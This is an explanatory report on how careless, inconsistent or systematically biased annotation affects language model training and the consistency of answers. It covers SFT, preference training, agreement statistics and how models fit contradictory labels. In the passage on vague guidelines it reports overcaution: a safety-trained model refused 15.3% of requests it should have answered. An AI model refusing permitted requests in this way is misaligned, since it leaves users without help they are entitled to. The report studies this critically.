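# Annotation quality and the consistency of language model responses

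## Labels, training stages and what consistency means

Large language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of words of text. They learn much of how to answer later, from a far smaller set of labels. A label records what a good response looks like. It can be an example answer, a judgment of which of two answers is better, or a stored correct answer. The annotator is the person or model that produces labels, and the guideline is the set of written instructions that define a correct label. Developers train the model to fit the labels, including any mistakes, so careless labelling can change both what the model answers and how consistently it gives the same answer.

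*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and includes part of the guideline for the annotators who judged the model's responses. One of the guideline's examples is the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" Clinton has never been to jail. OpenAI told its annotators that a response should refute the premise, and that "It's not totally clear" was the wrong reply. The table shows invented records that a careful annotator and a careless one might leave for this question.

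| Record | Careful annotator | Careless annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Example answer | "She didn't. Hillary Clinton has never been to jail." | "It's not totally clear why she went to jail." |
| Verdict on response A (refutes the premise) and response B (hedges at length) | A is better | B is better |
| Stored correct answer | False premise: no jail term | Reasons unclear |

Each record in the right-hand column has the correct format, and the hedge reads as cautious and polite, which is probably why a hurried annotator would pick it. A training program processes both columns in the same way.

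### The kinds of label and the training stages that use them

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training (the training that follows pretraining). Given the input "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a pretrained Llama model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained model given the same input named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

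**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a pretrained model further on inputs paired with demonstrations, which are example responses for the model to imitate. Each update raises the probability of the demonstration's words, given the input and the words before them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for SFT. SFT has no built-in way to reject a bad demonstration, so it trains the model to imitate the bad ones too.

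**Reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning** uses preference labels, each of which records which of two responses an annotator judged better. Developers first train a reward model, which takes an input x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). The usual formula sets the probability that response A beats response B at σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. The language model, now called the policy, then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model. At OpenAI, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt to train the reward model, while the reinforcement learning stage used 31,000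 prompts and no human labels. In that stage, an annotator's mistake could affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** also uses preference labels but skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can train the policy directly on the pairs, with a single loss that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, the preferred response can become less probable while the margin widens, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 6*.

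**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** uses answer keys, each of which is either the stored correct answer to a problem or a test that a correct response passes. A program or model called the checker compares each response with the key and gives the reward, for instance by matching the final number in a mathematics problem or running code. The name dates from the Tülu 3 project of 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made the method popular in 2025. According to Lambert, developers have since moved a growing share of their computing power to RLVR.

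A preference label, unlike a demonstration or an answer key, only compares responses. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that SFT and RLVR presuppose a correct answer, whereas developers use preferences when there is none, as when choosing the better of two poems. Even when a correct answer exists, the preferred response may simply be the less wrong of two wrong ones, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*. If both responses to the jail question had hedged, an annotator following the guideline exactly would still have had to prefer one of them or record a tie.

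### Precision and response consistency

After any training stage, the model assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to an input x. This probability distribution is the input-output link for x. Two quantities describe how good the link is.

The precision of the link is the probability that the model, given x, produces a response the guideline accepts. It equals the sum of π(y | x) over all accepted responses y.

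Response consistency is the probability that two responses agree. Suppose that responses with the same meaning count as one answer, and that answer a has probability p(a). Two independent samples for the same input then agree with probability Σ p(a)², the sum of the squared probabilities. For two wordings of a question, with probabilities p(a) and q(a), the figure is Σ p(a)q(a). Applied to the jail question, the definitions give:

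| What the model does | Precision | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always refutes the premise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refutes it 60% of the time, otherwise gives the same hedge | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Refutes it 60% of the time, otherwise gives one of four different wrong answers, 10% each | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Always gives the same hedge | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The bottom row shows a model that is consistent and wrong. A user who checked it by asking the question five times would be wrongly reassured. High precision does guarantee high consistency when only one answer is acceptable. For example, a precision of 0.95 guarantees a consistency of at least 0.95², or about 0.90. This guarantee doesn't hold for open-ended requests. A model that writes a different good poem every time has perfect precision and almost no consistency, but its inconsistency is not a fault.

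Rafailov and colleagues use an example to separate what a model knows from how it responds. They write that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers. A model that asserted it half the time and was right the other half would score 0.5 on both measures.

### How researchers measure consistency

The most direct way to measure consistency is to submit the same input many times. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) did this with profiles of survey respondents whose answers the models had to predict. Over ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.970 and 0.984 on Krippendorff's α, an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.600 on one survey measure and 0.769 on the other. The runs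 used a temperature of 0.2, which concentrates sampling on the most probable words, so the models were probably at their most consistent. A high α also does not mean that the predictions matched the respondents' real answers.

The other method is to reword the input. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, discarded paraphrases that a language model or a separate entailment test flagged as changing the meaning, and put the rest to 13 models. They switched off random sampling so that any variation came from the wording. Average accuracy mostly moved by less than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across wordings, yet its result changed with at least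 one wording on 29.7% of the questions. The gains and losses cancelled out in the average. For the least stable combination of model and benchmark, 47% of questions had conflicting results.

Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement, and the true rate of disagreement must be higher than these figures. On the other hand, their models, which run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and include small open ones, are all far behind the models of late 2026. They found that larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were steadier. Because they tested finished models, their results show that the instability exists, but not how much of it comes from labels and how much from pretraining.

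The experiment shows that repeated sampling and paraphrasing can give different results when used to measure consistency. With random sampling off, a model should give the same answer to the same input every time, so repeated sampling would show perfect consistency even for the models that changed their answers when the input was paraphrased.

This literature also includes actual cases of consistent error. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models chose at least two different answers on 15% to 30% of questions when the wording varied. A few models were much more consistent, often with low accuracy.

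Open-ended responses have no answer options to compare, so researchers measure how similar the texts are instead. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 responses from each of 42 models to 150 prompts (30 queries in five variants each), converted the responses into numerical vectors and compared those. Rewording the prompt lowered the average similarity by only 0.04. This seems at odds with the paraphrase results for factual questions, but similarity is a crude measure of consistency. "She went to jail" and "She never went to jail" contradict each other, yet a similarity score may well place them close together because they share a subject and most of their words.

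### Random and systematic label errors

A random label error is unrelated to the content of the item, while a systematic one depends on some feature of the item, the response or the annotator. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It describes random error as variation that doesn't push the labels in any direction, and systematic error as predictable distortion, such as when a model used as an annotator always misclassifies certain topics.

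The same share of wrong labels can come from different kinds of error. One annotator might press the wrong key in one comparison out of ten, whatever the responses are. Another might always pick the longer response, which is the worse one in one comparison out of ten. Both have a flip rate (ε, the share of two-way labels that point the wrong way) of 0.1. If three annotators of the first type make their errors independently, their majority vote is wrong in 2.8% of comparisons. With three of the second type, the vote is still wrong in 10%, and all three annotators agree on every one of those wrong labels.

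*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the same problem in databases of measurements that software extracts from scientific papers. Correct values from other sources outnumber a random error, but a misread unit that recurs in every paper can become the majority value. No purely statistical test can then distinguish it from the correct value. Detecting it requires outside knowledge, such as physics or a record of where each number came from.

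Random and systematic label errors should have different effects on a model's precision and consistency during training. Random errors spread some probability over wrong responses, which tends to lower both. Systematic errors repeatedly reinforce the same wrong response to similar inputs, so where they outweigh the correct labels, consistency can stay high while precision falls sharply.

Researchers do not all use "systematic" and "random" in the same way. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reserves "systematic" for errors that stem from ambiguity in the task, and classes all errors attributable to the annotator as "random", including those caused by fatigue, lapses of attention or lack of expertise. Under the definitions in this report, lack of expertise will often produce systematic errors, because an annotator who misunderstands a topic will repeatedly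 get it wrong.

### What rigorous labelling involves

Rigorous labelling begins with a specific guideline. Annotators told only to choose the better response can still disagree about the jail question, which a rule about false premises would settle. Teams usually arrive at such rules by trial. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the traditional procedure, in which several annotators label the same documents in a pilot phase, and the team measures how often they agree and rewrites the guideline wherever ambiguity caused the differences. Before their work counts, annotators who join later practise on documents with known correct labels.

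OpenAI screened applicants for the InstructGPT annotation work, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on comparisons and on flagging sensitive speech. Its researchers also answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. Even so, its trained annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Lambert writes that commercial buyers of preference labels expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality.

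Checking labels requires more than one annotator per item. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of preference labels, required three to five independent annotators per sample and a justification of one or two sentences for each choice. For *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, two domain experts labelled every item independently and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The experts had agreed on 96% of items before this step.

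Adjudication assumes that a dispute has a right answer, as the jail question does. That assumption is less certain for preferences, and researchers handle disagreements about them differently. The HelpSteer3 team excluded samples on which annotators still disagreed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that disagreement often reflects real differences in values, and that developers should release each annotator's labels instead of an average. Both positions seem right within limits. Factual disputes need an adjudicator, but a ruling on a matter of taste replaces several honest labels with one person's opinion.

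It is hard to tell from outside how often developers and researchers work to this standard. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers stated how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but mentioned annotator training for only 18.7% and released the guideline for 34.1%. Some of the papers that omit these details no doubt describe careful work. Good practice is also expensive. To test their method, Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €6,300 in staff time labelling 72 tasks by hand, with two independent annotators and a third for unresolved disputes. Commercial developers disclose even less. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis according to which the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting after 2022 who their annotators were or how they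 had trained them.

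## Where annotation errors come from and how agreement is measured

Developers disclose little about their annotators, so much of what outsiders know about labelling errors comes from a few company papers, interviews with annotators, and experiments in which people labelled the same items more than once. The causes range from unclear instructions to sabotage, and the errors can be random or systematic depending on the cause.

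### Vague guidelines

When a guideline leaves a question open, annotators settle it themselves, and people with similar backgrounds often settle it in the same way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. Annotators ranked possible responses to users who had mentioned self-harm, and some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. These annotators may have been careful and simply picked what would help someone near them. But the error was systematic, so a reward model trained on enough such labels would probably favour the US number wherever the user lived.

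Mu and colleagues warn that underspecified safety instructions can also make a model overcautious or judgmental. They contrast general instructions, such as choosing the less harmful response, with narrow rules, such as that a refusal should contain a short apology and should not criticise the user. In a simplified version of their scoring rule, a refusal gets 7 points minus one for each undesirable quality, while a response with disallowed content gets 1. Narrow rules also suit models that act as annotators. Mu and colleagues split their policy into yes-or-no statements about each response, which their largest model judged correctly 93.6% of the time and their smallest only 43.8%.

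Vague wording in annotation instructions can't be the whole explanation for overcautious models. Mu and colleagues trained a model on safety labels from annotators who had detailed scoring guidelines and several months of practice on similar prompts. In a human evaluation, the model gave no unsafe responses but refused 15.3% of the requests it should have answered, compared with 1.9% for a model trained without any safety labels.

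A guideline can also be too precise. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting annotators to agree. Agreement was high, but a show of funny home videos ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to rely on people's ordinary understanding of such concepts. This advice seems right for violence on television, but less so for the hotline, where one sentence about the user's location might have prevented the error.

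### Deadlines, pay and expertise

The best-documented recent case of poor working conditions is at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose employees rate responses from Google's Gemini models. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the newspaper's interviews with ten of Google's AI trainers, who said they worked isolated from each other and faced ever tighter deadlines. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a summary of the same reporting, adds that the guidelines changed rapidly. In April 2025, GlobalLogic employees published a letter demanding better pay parity and job security, according to The Nation (2025). These complaints are not unique to GlobalLogic. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, lists problems including unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training.

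These accounts come from workers with grievances and do not include error rates, but the conditions they describe could lead to errors. An annotator with too little time to check a long answer has to judge it by its length, tone or opening lines. An annotator whose guideline changed last week may still be applying the old version.

Extra time does not help an annotator who lacks the knowledge to judge the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed people's harm ratings of paired requests that had the same meaning but different wording. On two technical pairs, one about a nuclear reactor and one about software security, 24% and 22% of annotators scored the two wordings more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. Only 5% did so for a pair of questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. This suggests that people who can't assess a technical request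 react to its vocabulary. The comparison is imperfect, though, because nearly everyone rated the Goldman Sachs questions as harmless, so their scores could not differ much.

### Chatbots and sabotage

Some annotators hand the work to a chatbot. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people each. One said that supervisors dismissed people for using AI "all the time". Another admitted doing so and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Reviewers look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. According to an internal document, they must not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, or explain their suspicions to the annotator, who could then hide the signs better.

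Annotators who consult the same chatbot will copy the same mistakes and so appear to confirm each other, even though the chatbot might well label more accurately than a tired annotator. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found that language models used as annotators tended to agree with each other more than humans did, which they suggest may indicate bias and a lack of diversity in the models.

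Cox also interviewed a contractor who worked on projects for various AI companies and either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. If one annotator supplied 5% of the labels at random and all the others were perfect, the flip rate would be 2.5%. If that annotator always picked the worse response, it would be 5%. The contractor may be right about one person, but the damage grows in proportion to the number of people who do the same.

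### The agreement rate, kappa and alpha

Developers can't see most of these errors directly, so they measure how often annotators agree. The agreement rate A is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two people who label by tossing coins will agree on about half of the items that have two possible labels.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If C is the agreement rate expected by chance, then

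κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

C is the sum, across all labels, of the share of items to which one annotator gave the label multiplied by the share to which the other annotator gave it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The table shows two invented sets of 100 responses that two annotators marked as safe or harmful.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
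|---|---|---|
| Both mark safe | 40 | 90 |
| Both mark harmful | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first annotator marks harmful | 10 | 4 |
| Only the second annotator marks harmful | 10 | 4 |
| Agreement rate A | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement C | 0.50 | 0.887 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.29 |

In the lopsided set, each annotator marked 94 responses safe and 6 harmful, so C = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. The annotators agreed more often than in the balanced set, but kappa is less than half as high. Nearly all their agreement was on responses they both marked safe, and two people could reach that much agreement by marking almost everything safe. They agreed on only two of the six responses that each marked harmful.

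A kappa of 0.29 is a useful warning for someone building a harm filter, but it doesn't prove that the annotators were careless, because kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose that two annotators independently mislabel 10% of responses. Kappa is 0.64 if half of the responses are harmful, but only about 0.25 if 5% are, even though the annotators are equally accurate in both cases.

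Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is the average difference between labels on the same item, and expected disagreement is the average difference between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the lopsided set these are 0.08 and 0.113, which gives an alpha of 0.29, almost identical to kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa, however, because it works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with scores as well as categories. For scores, researchers usually square the difference, so a disagreement between 100 and 0 counts a hundred times as much as one between 60 and 50.

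Kraus and Kroll recommend kappa for two annotators and alpha when some annotators have not seen every item. They advise against using the raw percentage to analyse agreement. The raw percentage is still useful for estimating how many labels are wrong.

### What agreement implies about errors

Suppose that each item has one correct label out of two, and that two annotators err independently, each with probability ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

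A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2A − 1 = 1 − 4ε + 4ε², which is (1 − 2ε)². If annotators do better than guessing, it follows that

1 − 2ε = √(2A − 1), or ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The 73% agreement among OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators would imply a flip rate of about 0.16, and 63% agreement would imply about 0.25. In preference labelling, where a developer can shuffle the order of the two responses, chance agreement should be close to one half. Kappa is then 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

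The formula underestimates the flip rate when annotators share errors. Suppose that the same feature, such as a confident tone, misleads both annotators on 10% of items, and that each errs independently on 10% of the rest. The true flip rate is 0.19, but the annotators agree on 83.8% of items, so the formula gives 0.09. Kappa and alpha also fail to detect shared errors. Two annotators who always prefer the longer response will score a perfect 1 on both measures.

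The formula also underestimates the flip rate when items differ in difficulty. If half of the items are so easy that nobody makes a mistake and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses, the average flip rate is 0.25. The annotators agree on 75% of items, and from that agreement the formula gives a flip rate of 0.15.

The average flip rate can at least be bounded if errors are independent on each item and annotators never do worse than guessing. Under those conditions, (1 − 2ε)² can't exceed 1 − 2ε for any item, so the flip rate averaged over all items is at most 1 − A. The formula gives the lower limit. An agreement rate of 73% is compatible with an average flip rate anywhere from 0.16 to 0.27, and 63% with one from 0.25 to 0.37. Shared errors can push the true rate above these ranges, and this can't be detected from agreement data. Comparing the labels with those of a reliable expert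 measures the true rate directly, because the rate of disagreement with someone who is always right is the flip rate.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Developers can also ask the same annotator the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this tests whether the annotator had a view to record, which is a more basic matter than accuracy. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

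Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful a request is. They looked for pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, so a few bad annotators can't account for the result.

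These percentages include some reasonable differences. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same response text, and people may well give different scores to different responses. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these differed in substance. In one, the first request concerned gaining the trust of children under 12 and the second concerned teenagers. According to the breakdown in their appendix, in about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies the annotator gave the higher score to the request that the researchers also considered worse. On the other three pairs, which had equivalent meaning, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. The PRISM figure also depends on how the pairs are selected. In a check on a larger pool of 43,933 pairs, the rate was 54.9%.

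The strongest evidence is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave different scores to exactly the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores were 15 to 90 points apart. One annotator scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no real preference | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
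| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the annotator misreads the response or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The neutral reply about West could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another, so "constructed preference" is a plausible description. The other classifications also depend on judgment, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, the table doesn't show how common each type is among all labels.

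They then tested whether inconsistency affects the final verdicts. For each PluriHarms annotator, they compared the variation in ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the variation across random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. Removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were purely random error, there would be no reason to expect inconsistent annotators to be more lenient.

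However, an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild from severe requests on the same theme will also look inconsistent by this measure, because their ratings vary within the theme. The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. In simulations that sampled five annotators at a time, using only the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. Some verdicts may have flipped because fewer people were used, and a comparison with a random half of the annotators would help to show how many.

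In reply to alternative views, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better statistical models of annotators may not absorb the inconsistency. A label with no information about values needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording, they say, and a standard error model is poorly suited to a bias towards leniency. They also argue that systematic errors may not average out at scale. They calculate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job.

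Another possible explanation is that annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. This is a reasonable answer for the reactor requests but less convincing for the greeting, since a bored annotator moving a slider could easily produce scores of 10, 50 and 100. The cause of the greeting's scores may matter little in practice, because they are uninformative either way.

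Ghafouri and colleagues concede that human preferences may become less important as developers turn to rewards that a program can check, although safety training and personalisation still rely on those preferences. They also concede that the effects on finished models may be small. They did not train any reward models on filtered labels, and they say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting would improve one.

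### Disagreement as a difference in values

Researchers who favour pluralistic alignment, in which a model reflects a range of human values, do not consider some disagreement between annotators to be error. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale. Disagreement on tasks at one end, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, means that someone has made a mistake. Tasks at the other end, such as identifying sexist language, require annotators to draw on their own experience and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement on these tasks is information that researchers should keep, although some of it will still be error.

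Averaging labels can erase real differences in preference. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a medical question, 40% prefer a gentle one, and everyone labels honestly. Two randomly chosen annotators will agree 52% of the time. The formula above gives a flip rate of 0.4, which counts every label from the minority as an error. A majority vote over a large group would favour the blunt answer every time. A model trained on the result could be highly consistent and still never give 40% of its users the kind of answer they wanted.

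Repeating the question helps to separate these cases. People who prefer gentle answers should choose them again a week later, whereas people who were guessing will often switch. The two positions are therefore more compatible than they seem, because a developer has good reason to preserve a stable difference in values but no reason to preserve one annotator's changing opinions of "Hello".

Repeating the annotation does not settle every case, because two annotators can each be consistent and still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three might agree on what makes a response informative if asked. A clearer guideline would resolve this kind of disagreement, whereas a separate model for each annotator would preserve the misunderstanding.

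### Rating one response or comparing two

Labels also depend on whether annotators score each response separately or choose between two. Most developers train on comparisons, according to Lambert, though some datasets create these from scores by pairing the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one. The usual argument for comparisons is that people find them easier and so make them more reliably.

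Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and gave them an hour of training. Each annotator rated responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs, with the option of no preference. Every item had two annotators. To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the individual ratings into preferences for the higher-scoring response.

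| Agreement between two annotators | Individual ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one had no preference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for preferences | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format was clearly more reliable. (The flip-rate formula doesn't apply to these figures, because annotators had three options.) More surprisingly, the same annotator expressed the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different annotators agreed within one format.

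Annotators also disagreed on different items in the two formats. Only about a quarter of the items on which they strongly disagreed in one format also drew strong disagreement in the other, and disagreement levels in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that the two formats may measure related but different things. Someone comparing two responses may notice a difference that seems unimportant when each is read alone.

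These annotators were students, and the researchers kept the instructions generic to encourage personal interpretations. Trained annotators with a detailed guideline might well agree more, and might favour one format over the other. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that comparisons are inherently reliable.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried combining the formats, which gave each item four labels. Overall agreement barely changed, with an alpha of 0.45 against 0.44 for comparisons alone. On the items that had caused strong disagreement, alpha rose from −0.69 to −0.11, which is still no better than chance. They suggest that combining the labels would have much the same effect as discarding those items.

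## How a model fits labels that contradict each other

Annotators who guess, misread the guideline or change their minds leave contradictory labels in the training data. Suppose a shop is training a model to answer customers, and its data includes 100 near-identical refund requests that all qualify under the guideline. The annotators label 80 "refund" and 20 "no refund", and nothing in the 20 messages explains the difference. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses all 100 labels, so the model that fits them best grants such requests 80% of the time.

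### Why the best fit copies the split

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a single label the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model assigns to that label. The loss is zero when the model gives the label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. If q is the probability of "refund", the average loss over the 100 requests is

L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

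The slope of this curve is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.8.

| Probability of "refund" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 |

If 20 of 100 labels were wrong, a model that followed the guideline 99% of the time would have nearly twice the loss of one that followed it 80% of the time, because each wrong label would add 4.6 to the total.

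The result holds for any number of possible answers. If p(a) is the share of labels that give answer a, and q(a) is the model's probability for it, the average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(a) ln q(a) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

The part containing only p depends only on the labels, so training can't change it. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q(a) = p(a) for every answer. Similarly, a reward model trained on preference labels fits the share of annotators who preferred each response.

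The same balance appears in the individual training updates. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) derive the average gradient, which is q − p for each answer's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. When the model's probability of "refund" is 0.8, each "refund" label raises that answer's score in proportion to 0.2, and each "no refund" label lowers it in proportion to 0.8. With 80 "refund" labels and 20 "no refund" labels, the increases (80 × 0.2 = 16) and decreases (20 × 0.8 = 16) cancel, so the probability stays at 0.8.

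Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested how models fit contradictory labels, using 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. They trained one model on the full distribution of votes for each photograph and another on a single vote, drawn again on each pass through the data. The two models predicted the distribution of human votes on new photographs about equally well, with losses of 0.510 and 0.505, so the second model had learned the annotators' disagreement from single votes that contradicted each other. A model trained only on the majority vote did worse, with a loss of 0.728.

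Language models come close to matching the proportions of correct and incorrect answers in their training data when the incorrect answers follow a rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed one false rule, models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters gave the correct answer 49% to 51% of the probability the two answers shared. When the errors were random, the correct answer's share rose to 54% to 57%, measured against every error that could have occurred. Models therefore seem to slightly favour correct answers when errors have no pattern, but far too little to correct the errors. The split was also uneven for one false rule of a different design, where a smaller model gave the correct answer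 56%.

### Temperature as a majority vote

At temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the refund model has a precision of 0.80 and a consistency of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two annotators who each get a random fifth of the labels wrong also agree 68% of the time, so in the idealised case the model agrees with itself as often as its annotators agree with each other.

A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.94 and 0.06. Near 0, the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

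| Labels | Temperature | Precision | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 80 to 20 | Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98 to 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

In the bottom row, the shop has clarified its guideline and the annotators then make only two mistakes. This helps more than halving the temperature, and it doesn't make the model's other responses less varied.

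A model that always gives its most likely answer is in effect taking a majority vote among its annotators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this lets a model outperform the people it imitates. They assumed that every annotator is equally likely to label any given input. A model that fits the labels perfectly then reproduces the annotators' average behaviour, so at temperature 1 its average score can't exceed that of the best annotator. At a low enough temperature it can, if the annotators' most common answers score better than the best annotator does.

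Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, played only by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained moves and results but no ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions in each game, which fits the idea that different weak players blunder in different ways and a vote cancels the blunders out.

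The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its data was less varied, and they did find less variety in the moves that these players made in common positions. They argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The comparison involves only three models, so this explanation is tentative.

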